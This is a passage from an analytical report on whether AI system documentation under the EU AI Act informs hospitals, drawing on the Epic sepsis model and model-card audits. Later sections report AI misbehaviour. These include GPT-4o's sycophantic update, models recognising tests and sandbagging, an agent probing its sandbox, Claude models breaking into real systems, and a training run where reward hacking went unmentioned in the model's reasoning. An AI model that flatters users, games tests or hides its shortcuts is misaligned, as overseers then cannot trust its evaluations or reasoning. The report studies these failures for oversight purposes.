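The strongest evidence is for written information that describes, in a sentence or two, a kind of case in which the system fails, and that appears when somebody has to decide about such a case. Cabrera and colleagues made every description specific, brief and timely, so their experiment cannot show which of these features mattered most. It is therefore unclear how much a specific sentence would help if it were on page 12 of a manual.

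Providers can make the main warnings specific and brief. Getting them to staff at the right time is harder, but a hospital can help by posting them where they apply. If a risk score is unreliable for dialysis patients, for example, a notice in the dialysis unit will reach the nurses who need it without a change to the software.

Other common features of instructions have weaker support. The evidence on general warnings is mixed, and long justifications can make wrong outputs more convincing. Approval marks make patients more willing to use a system, but the experiments do not show that they improve decisions. An overall accuracy figure is necessary for comparing products, but none of these experiments shows that it helps a nurse decide which alerts to accept. Some of these features may turn out to work in proper tests, especially tests with professionals who use one system for months.

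The experiments also leave out many of the decisions a hospital needs instructions for. Participants judged reviews, birds, scans or quiz answers one at a time. They did not choose between competing products, set the score at which an alarm sounds or decide how many nurses should respond. A document may be more useful for these decisions, because the people making them do not have to recall a warning during a shift.

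None of the reviews by Jackson and colleagues, Raees and Papangelis, or Blanchard and colleagues describes a test of how full Article 13 instructions affect real deployers' decisions. A group of hospitals could run one before the duty begins by giving full instructions to a randomly chosen half of its wards and a basic user guide to the rest, then comparing how often staff accepted correct alerts and rejected wrong ones. Doctors would have to review patients' records to decide which alerts were correct, because an alert that leads to successful treatment can look like a false alarm afterwards.

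## Are the documents complete and accurate?

In most experiments on written information, the researchers know whether their statements about the AI system are true. A hospital that buys a risk score often has only the provider's assurance that the documents are accurate. The provider may have left out a fact, such as how often the score is wrong for dialysis patients. It may have written something too vague to act on, such as "performance may vary". Or it may have given a figure that was right where it tested the system but is wrong on the hospital's own wards.

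A hospital can notice missing or vague information and ask the provider for more detail. A precise figure that is wrong for the hospital's patients is harder to catch, because it looks like a correct one.

### Missing facts

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest audit of AI documents. It used keywords to check which sections developers had filled in on 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, as of October 2022.

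| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they had trained a model far more often than how well it worked. Only 26.9% of completed evaluation sections contained results, the main thing a user would look for. That is about 4% of all cards, although a keyword search may have missed results elsewhere on a card. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so the averages include many amateur projects. A company selling medical software would probably provide better documentation.

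Newer cards seem to have similar gaps. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined five cards that earlier studies had praised and five from models that were popular in early 2025. All ten covered the quality of the data, training or test results. None explained what affects the model's accuracy or how the developers would keep it accurate. Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to cover both subjects. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common these gaps are, but even the five praised cards had them.

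Users' questions can also reveal what is missing. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025), in *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, collected 11,278 discussions on Hugging Face in which people asked about a model. They compared a sample of 419 with a standard template for model cards and found that a card following the template could have answered 178 of them (42.5%). They found that the answer was already available when the user asked in only 22 cases. For most of the 178, the developer had apparently left the answer out, so more careful reading would not have helped. The study can't show how often cards succeed, because people who find an answer have no reason to ask.

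The template had no place for many of the other questions, including 82 about how to use the model. Nearly a third of the 11,278 discussions had received no reply when the researchers collected them.

Large AI companies vary widely in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. Each developer could earn up to 100 points for publishing particular facts. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, those two companies disclosed nothing about their models' risks or any steps to reduce them.

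The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that companies became more secretive. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also assessed a different set of companies. Some reversals were real, though. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

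The index's findings on testing are more relevant to a hospital than many of its other facts, such as a developer's water use or organisation chart, which a hospital does not need. Companies usually published results on what their models can do and what risks they pose, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorised answers, so its score may not show how it will handle new cases.

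The strongest objection to citing these disclosures against Article 13 is that they were all voluntary. Once the article applies, a provider that leaves out its system's accuracy will be breaking the law, and an authority can easily spot the omission. Legislation is therefore more likely to fix missing facts than the other two faults, though it helps less if the provider never measured the fact.

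### Warnings too vague to use

A provider can fill in every section and still tell the hospital very little. In earlier editions of the transparency index, companies earned a point for describing a language model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". Wan and colleagues decided such descriptions were not useful and tightened the rule.

Limitations sections have a similar problem. Liang and colleagues found that, on the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production. These may protect the developer but do little to help the user. Across the whole sample, only about three in ten limitations sections discussed the limits of the data, and about as many discussed the limits of the model. The proportions were similar for the top 100.

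Language models usually carry a warning that they can make mistakes. This is true of every model, but leading models differ greatly in how they behave when they do not know something. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm counts how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it did not know, as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly.

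| Model | Developer | Tested | Guessed when it did not answer correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

A doctor who asks one of these models about a rare drug interaction would want to know whether it tends to guess. The general warning applies equally to all four models, so it doesn't help the doctor choose between them or decide how carefully to check an answer.

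Providers would have to explain such a figure, because a reader could easily mistake 59% for the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and answers 59% of the other 20 wrongly, which makes about 12 wrong answers. Another answers only 40 correctly and 11% of the other 60 wrongly, which makes about 7. The second model misleads the doctor less often but leaves about 53 questions unanswered. Which model is better depends on how easily the doctor can find the answers elsewhere.

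These rates come from factual questions, so a model might behave differently when it summarises a patient's record. A provider could also measure the rates for summaries and put the result in the instructions in place of the general warning.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a precise but misleading figure concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model to warn hospitals about it. Every 15 minutes, the model calculated a risk score for each patient from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

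Epic's information sheet for its sepsis model gave an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. The value is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an area under the curve of 0.63 for Epic's model across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals. It also counts the outcomes of alerts raised at a score of 6 or more, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

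| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but most of its other correct alerts were for patients whom doctors were already treating promptly.

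A man whose hospital used Epic's records told MedCity News (2021) that warnings seemed to appear two or three times a day. He thought they caused nurses "a lot of moral distress" because each one made them wonder whether they were failing the patient. A nurse could not have foreseen this from the information sheet, which gave an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. That measure does not show how many alerts will be false.

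### Why did the figures differ?

Epic reported better accuracy than the researchers found, but the two had defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, who explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the official US ones and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but had used a definition that was not clinically meaningful.

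The figure was therefore accurate, but it did not show whether the model could warn hospitals about sepsis before their own staff noticed it, which is what they wanted to know. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that examined this. When the researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or medical tests, the model did no better than a coin toss. One likely reason is that its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection.

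Epic disputed the 2021 study on the grounds that the researchers had defined sepsis differently, ignored two published studies and not calibrated the model to their own patients (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*). The last objection is fair if calibration means retraining the model. If it only means rescaling the scores, it would change which scores trigger an alert but could not improve the area under the curve, because patients would still be ranked in the same order.

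Epic also pointed out that over 2,300 hospitals and 48,000 clinics had access to its models and documentation. The researchers knew how Epic had defined sepsis, so an expert might have spotted the problem from the definition. But no one could have calculated the Michigan figure of 0.63 from a description of the method, because doing so took tens of thousands of patient records.

The 0.63 figure would not have been right for every other hospital either. A later study of the same model covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals and found results from 0.54 to 0.72, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across all outside evaluations. Epic's figure was therefore about right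 in some places, but in others the model was useless.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's past patients and uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that sepsis has no universally accepted definition and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed the first model.

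This time the developer's figures were broadly accurate. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found 0.82 to 0.92 in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The table shows the new version's results when each site set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

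| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases without a reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites. Even at the best site, about three in four patients with an alert did not have sepsis. No single set of instructions could have stated a threshold or a share of false alarms that was correct for all four health systems.

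The last row of the table comes from a limitation that Epic did disclose. Epic told hospitals that scores in the first hour are unreliable for patients without a blood count. Hospitals can act on a warning this specific, but each still has to find out how many of its patients with sepsis the limitation affects. The share was three times as high in Michigan as at Emory.

The evaluation may overstate the model's accuracy. The model was already in use, so its alerts may have led doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. All four sites had also adjusted the model to their own patients beforehand, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step.

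An improved model does not help hospitals that keep the old one. Epic reported that 95 health care organisations were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

### Are developers' figures usually too high?

Sepsis is unusually hard to define, so it would be unfair to judge every provider by this case. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's figures for several models with the combined results of outside evaluations. The sepsis figures are for the first version of the model.

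| What the model predicts | Area under the curve, Epic | Area under the curve, outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure was higher in every row, but the differences for deterioration and readmission were small. The deterioration model is the closest real equivalent to the ward's risk score. Epic's figure for it was almost exactly right on average, but individual results ranged from 0.63, in a small group of COVID-19 patients, to 0.85. A figure that is accurate on average can therefore be far off for a particular hospital or group of patients.

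The comparison is also limited. Only two studies covered missed appointments, and some evaluations included only people with a specific condition, such as cancer, for whom a general model may do worse. Researchers may be more likely to test a model they already distrust.

### Claims that regulators challenged

US authorities have challenged a few accuracy claims under ordinary consumer protection law. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement after an investigation concluded that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said its rate was accurate. The attorney general did not publish a measured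 rate for comparison.

Such a low rate is very hard to prove. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in no more than 1 in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors, assuming that errors occur independently. A hospital could not do that itself, so the provider's method of measurement matters as much as the number. The state's settlement largely requires Pieces to provide better documentation. If Pieces advertises such figures, it must explain what they mean and how it calculated them, and it must tell customers about known risks and limitations.

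Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the company, independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text, hardly better than guessing. The commission also alleged that Workado had presented the tool as trained on a wide range of material, although the underlying model was trained to work on academic writing.

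The commission finalised a settlement in August 2025 that bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Neither company had to pay a fine, and no court decided whether either claim was false.

### What providers gain and lose by candour

A provider usually designs the tests, chooses which results to report and writes the document. It can produce a flattering figure without lying, for example by testing at a hospital where the system works well or by choosing an easier definition of the illness. Suppose one company tests its system at ten varied hospitals and reports that it catches 75% of deteriorating patients. Its competitor tests at one favourable hospital and reports 85%. A purchasing committee that compares only these figures will choose the competitor.

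Some evidence suggests that developers benefit from openness. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads rose moderately compared with similar models. However, the comparison covered only the three weeks before and after the change, and it did not test the effect of admitting a serious fault.

In the transparency index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than those that sell to consumers, and they took the top three places. Business customers may ask harder questions. The result is encouraging for hospitals, which are also business customers. But Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta all finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

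### Does legal liability change this?

Defenders of documentation can reply that companies will write more carefully when a false statement can cost them money. Under the AI Act, a provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation, and courts must consider the instructions when they decide whether it was defective.

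These rules are almost entirely untested. Fines for breaching Article 13 cannot begin before December 2027, and the directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. For now, most of the evidence comes from American settlements like those with Pieces and Workado, which cost the companies little directly, though the publicity may have hurt them more.

Liability may also make documents vaguer. An authority can test a claim of 98% accuracy and find it false, but it can hardly disprove "results may vary", so cautious lawyers will prefer the vaguer wording. Article 13 limits this tactic by requiring accuracy figures, although providers can largely choose which measure to use.

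The Epic case would be difficult even under a strict law, because the company's figure of 0.76 to 0.83 was correct under its own definition. A hospital in Michigan's position might argue that Article 13 requires providers to state the accuracy that deployers can expect, and that this figure did not do so. To win that argument, the hospital would first have to test the model on its own patients.

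## Why does behaviour depart from an accurate document?

Suppose the provider of the risk score avoids all of these faults. It tests the score on this hospital's own patients and reports the results clearly, so the instructions are correct on the day the system goes live. The same instructions may be wrong a year later.

### Changes around an unchanged system

A system can drift even when its code stays the same. Suppose doctors in the training data ordered a blood lactate test mainly for their sickest patients, so the model learned to give a higher score to anyone who has had the test. If the hospital later starts testing everybody on admission, healthy patients will score higher too, more alerts will be false, and the provider's figures will be out of date.

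Conditions changed much more for Epic's sepsis model in 2020. A team including Karandeep Singh, who also worked on the Michigan evaluation of the model, counted its alerts at 24 US hospitals around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations, yet the daily number of alerts rose by 43%, so the number of alerts per patient more than doubled. An estimate of the staff's workload can therefore become useless within weeks. The count does not show how many of the extra alerts were false, because many of the remaining patients were seriously ill.

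Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to describe foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. A provider could foresee a change in laboratory routines and warn hospitals about it, but without knowing the new routine it could not say how much accuracy would fall. No provider could have documented the effect of a new virus in advance.

### Updates by the provider

Providers also change the systems themselves, and may not know what a change has done. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such case in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's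 standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The fault arose in training, when OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

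Tests before the release did not reveal the model's sycophancy. The automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. Better notes could have told users about every change OpenAI had made, but not about the sycophancy, which OpenAI had not noticed. Its Model Spec, the published rules on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The rules still described OpenAI's intentions correctly, but they were a poor guide to the model's actual behaviour for a few days.

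OpenAI gave no figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become, but even a moderate change could matter in a hospital. A doctor who types "this is probably just a virus, isn't it?" needs a system that will disagree when the patient's record points to something worse.

### Prompts, tools and effort settings

The same model can behave differently in two hospitals because other companies and the hospitals themselves control some of its settings. One such setting is the system prompt, the instructions a language model receives before the user's first message. In its description of the Model Spec, OpenAI distinguishes a small set of rules that nobody can override from a larger set of defaults that developers and users can change. OpenAI could therefore document a default correctly, and a software company could still switch it off before selling its product to a hospital.

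Changes to a system prompt can drastically alter how an AI system behaves. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments after an unauthorised change to its prompt, Chan writes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an article for the research organisation GovAI. Chan adds that the risk framework xAI issued the following month contained no measures to prevent such changes.

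An accurate description of a model can also be a poor guide to a system's behaviour if someone has connected the model to the wrong thing. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had built the tests as simulations without internet access, but a wrong setting connected the models to the open internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products, as is usual in such tests, so the incidents do not show how often a customer's copy would do the same.

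Effort settings control how much computing a model uses before it answers. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models followed the company's own rules in 596 short test conversations. GPT-5 Instant, the faster version, complied in 82% of them, and GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons at length first, complied in 89%. The slower version broke the rules about two fifths less often, so a single compliance rate for "GPT-5" would not have accurately described either version.

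Users may not know which model answered them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a product in which software called a router sends each question to a faster or a more thorough model, and smaller models take over when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as users' preferences, so the mix of answers can change even when OpenAI has not released a new model.

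The amount of computing a model uses also affects what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual limit on computing in tests of AI agents changes how capable they appear and how difficult a task they can complete. If a provider tests a model with a high limit and a hospital uses a low one to save money, the two may truthfully report different results.

Providers can reduce this problem by documenting the model's configuration, including the prompt, connected tools and effort setting, as well as the model itself. This is practical for the supplier of a finished medical product whose settings the hospital cannot change. It is much harder for the supplier of a general model, which thousands of companies configure differently.

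### Uses that the provider did not plan for

A risk score for adult wards has a clear intended purpose, and a nurse who uses it on a child can find out that it wasn't intended for children. General-purpose models have no such boundary, because people buy them for whatever tasks come up. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. It did not publish a measurement of the increase. Without doing anything wrong, users had shifted part of their use to a subject the company had tested less.

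Accuracy in one task can be a very poor guide to accuracy in another, as GPT-5.1's results for diagnosing and staging cancer showed. Suppose a provider documents a system for diagnosis and reports its accuracy at that task. A doctor impressed by its diagnoses then asks it to stage a tumour, which seems closely related, and the system answers just as fluently. The figure in the instructions is still correct for diagnosis, but it does not apply to staging.

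Chan points out that the developer of a general model serves too many kinds of customer to specify how the model should behave in each field. A company that builds a medical product on the model has more expertise and a stronger reason to specify how the model should behave in medicine, and Chan suggests that this company's document could be more useful than the original developer's.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A hospital that bought a general chatbot for writing letters and then officially adopted it for emergency triage could have to write the instructions for use itself. The rule is less useful when the change is gradual, with staff asking the chatbot about more and more things and no one deciding on a new purpose.

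### Models that recognise tests

Most figures in a provider's documents come from tests, but a language model may behave differently in a test than at work. It may detect signs that a situation is artificial, such as an implausible story or a company that does not exist, and change its behaviour in response. Readers assume that a system will behave the same way at work as it did in testing, which is safe for a simple risk score because it gives the same output whenever it receives the same measurements.

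Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of the cases it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and treats the rest as real, it will break the rule in 1% of tests (0.2 × 5%). The provider will report 1% in good faith, but the model will break the rule in 5% of the hospital's cases. Running more tests of the same kind will make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. As models get better at recognising tests, the reported figure will fall and the model will look safer, even though its behaviour in use has not changed.

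AI agents can find out a lot about where they are running. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for tests. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* covers 24 test environments in which the model had a chance to deceive. Within individual environments, Apollo Research found no consistent link between GPT-5 writing that someone might be testing it and how often it took covert actions. GPT-5 did take fewer covert actions overall when it wrote this, but that pattern came from differences between environments. The least realistic environments might,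 for example, also have given the model the least reason to deceive. Apollo Research therefore stopped treating the overall pattern as clear evidence that GPT-5 was honest because it had noticed the test.

A test result could also be too pessimistic if the model recognises the test. A model that takes a scenario for a puzzle or a game may break rules that it would follow in real use. Models can also be wrong about their situation, as in the four incidents at Anthropic, where Claude's instructions described a simulation but it was acting on real systems.

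Some laboratories' system cards now address the risk that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, the possibility that a model recognises a test of dangerous abilities and does badly on purpose. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reports a pilot that makes the test material more realistic. Before the release, OpenAI took recent conversations with an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and used them to estimate how often the new model would behave unsafely.

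Real conversations give a model fewer signs that it is being tested, and they reflect what people actually ask. But they come from the past, so if doctors use the new model for tasks they did not trust the old one with, the sample will contain few of those tasks. A hospital also cannot assume that its staff ask the same questions as the general public.

### What models write about themselves

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A provider might tell the hospital to read this reasoning to interpret an output. That advice could be sound at the time, but it stays sound only if the model continues to write down what influenced its answer.

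Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how training can weaken this connection. In one training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. In these shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking, the model earns a high mark without properly doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work. The penalty discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts, which does not necessarily discourage it from taking them.

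*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes measurements from Google's safety report. Over training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

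In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google sells, so 36.4% is not an estimate for a commercial product. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Asking a model how it behaves can't replace watching it work, because judging an action in conversation is a different task from deciding whether to take that action at work. A hospital that questioned a system before buying it could get good answers about patient safety and still learn little about what the system would do on the ward.

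### Published rules and measured behaviour

Some AI companies publish rules for their models' behaviour, so researchers can check whether the models follow them. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ran what they call the first systematic audit of this kind. They took 118 statements from three sets of rules, used a language model to write 20 test prompts for each, and had models judge whether the answers complied. For the main result, they used each company's own model as the judge, reasoning that it should at least satisfy the company's rules in its own judgement.

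| Company | Rules | Statements | Answers that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution (2023) | 49 | 82% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec (2025) | 46 | 76% |
| Google | Rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot (2022) | 23 | 64% |

These failure rates come from a test that was harder than ordinary use, because the researchers selected prompts that had produced a range of good and bad answers. Google's low score may also be unfair because, as Chan notes, it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to the company's models.

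Sometimes the rule was at fault. One OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked the answers as violations, although the situation called for CPR. Ahmed and colleagues attribute such low scores to the rule's wording. A hospital that read only the score would think the models had failed to help in an emergency.

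In OpenAI's own tests, Guo and Wolfe found that compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Some of the rise was to be expected, because OpenAI revised the rules after training the older models. An OpenAI model graded the answers, and the prompts were everyday requests that were not designed to trick the models. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by how important or common each situation is. A hospital therefore cannot conclude from the 87% figure that 13 in 100 answers will break a rule.

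Conflicts between rules cause many of the failures. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on scenarios that forced them to put one value ahead of another, selected from more than 300,000 that the researchers had generated. Rule violations were 5 to 13 times as frequent in scenarios where the models strongly disagreed. The researchers found rules that contradicted each other or were too general to separate a good answer from a poor one. For instance, if a patient asks a chatbot about a bad prognosis, rules to be honest and reassuring do not settle what it should answer. Even if both rules accurately describe what the developer wants, a reader could not predict the reply.

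### How does the AI Act treat changes?

The AI Act allows high-risk systems to change after sale, but it treats planned and unplanned changes differently. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe planned changes, meaning those the provider had already determined at the first conformity assessment. For the risk score, the provider might write that it will retrain the model every March on the previous year's patients and release the new version only if it still identifies at least 80% of those who deteriorate.

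Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. Other unplanned updates need no new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial.

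Planning changes in advance suits a risk score that the provider retrains once a year. It works much less well for a product built on a language model, because the model's supplier may release a new version every month or two. If each version counted as a substantial modification, it would need a new assessment. The provider of an employer's CV filter might manage that, since it usually does its own assessment, but for medical devices an outside body would have to assess new versions at that pace. The provider therefore has a strong incentive to write a broad plan, for instance one stating that it may replace the model with a newer one of similar quality. Hospitals would learn almost nothing from such a plan, and the EU AI Act does not specify how detailed a plan must be.

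The duty to reassess also depends on the provider noticing that something important has changed, which OpenAI failed to do with its GPT-4o update until after the release. ChatGPT is not in itself a high-risk system, so these rules would not have applied to it. But if the provider of a high-risk system had made a similar update, it would have expected a subtle change, seen good test results, and probably concluded in good faith that compliance was unaffected.

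Providers can avoid some of this by staying with one fixed version of a model and testing each replacement before they switch. The instructions then stay accurate for longer. However, customers have to wait for improvements and security fixes, and the supplier will eventually retire the old version.

Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to provide information, mainly to the authorities. Chan explains that the EU's code of practice for these models requires companies to submit the rules for their models' behaviour to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the Commission. Companies may also have to document how well their models follow the rules related to systemic risks, such as manipulation, but probably not the other rules. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* raises the question of which system prompt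 a company must submit when it deploys one model with many. A hospital uses its own prompt or its software supplier's, which may differ from the one submitted.

### Finding the gap

Defenders of documentation can argue that these departures show its value, because people can identify a broken promise only if the provider has made one. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's own Spec, which has a section on sycophancy. Without that section, OpenAI could have called the new tone a matter of taste.

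The audit by Ahmed and colleagues supports the same argument. They tested models from six companies but found suitable rules from only three. They could measure how well models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba followed other companies' rules, but could not show that these models departed from their own companies' promises, because they had no equivalent promises to test. Similarly, a hospital that finds only 14% of its alerts are correct has a much stronger complaint if the provider told it to expect 47%.

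A hospital can expose a fault by comparing a system's behaviour with its instructions, which is a good reason to require documents, especially precise ones. This use differs from the one in Article 13, which is to help the hospital interpret the system's output. A hospital that finds a fault this way has learned that it could not rely on the instructions for that purpose. Someone also has to measure the system's behaviour before making the comparison, and patients may be harmed in the meantime.

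Publishing the comparisons could also make the documents worse. Chan worries that developers under pressure to prove that their models follow the rules will make the rules vaguer, or leave out behaviour they expect to be difficult to achieve. As a partial answer, Chan suggests that developers could still work on the difficult behaviour privately and publish the rule once they succeed. Until then, the rules would omit some of the subjects on which a hospital most needs a warning.

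## What can make up for the limits of documents?

A hospital can find out that an AI system's instructions are wrong only if somebody measures how the system behaves on its wards. Hospitals and providers can also supplement the documents by training staff, putting information on the screen, monitoring the system after it goes live, and letting outsiders inspect it.

### Testing on the hospital's own patients

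Suppose the instructions for an alert system imply that 47% of alerts will be right, which is the figure for a hospital where one patient in ten is ill. Before any nurse sees an alert, the hospital runs the system silently and a doctor reviews the records of the first 100 patients it flags. Thirty of them really were ill. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* measured on *n* alerts is

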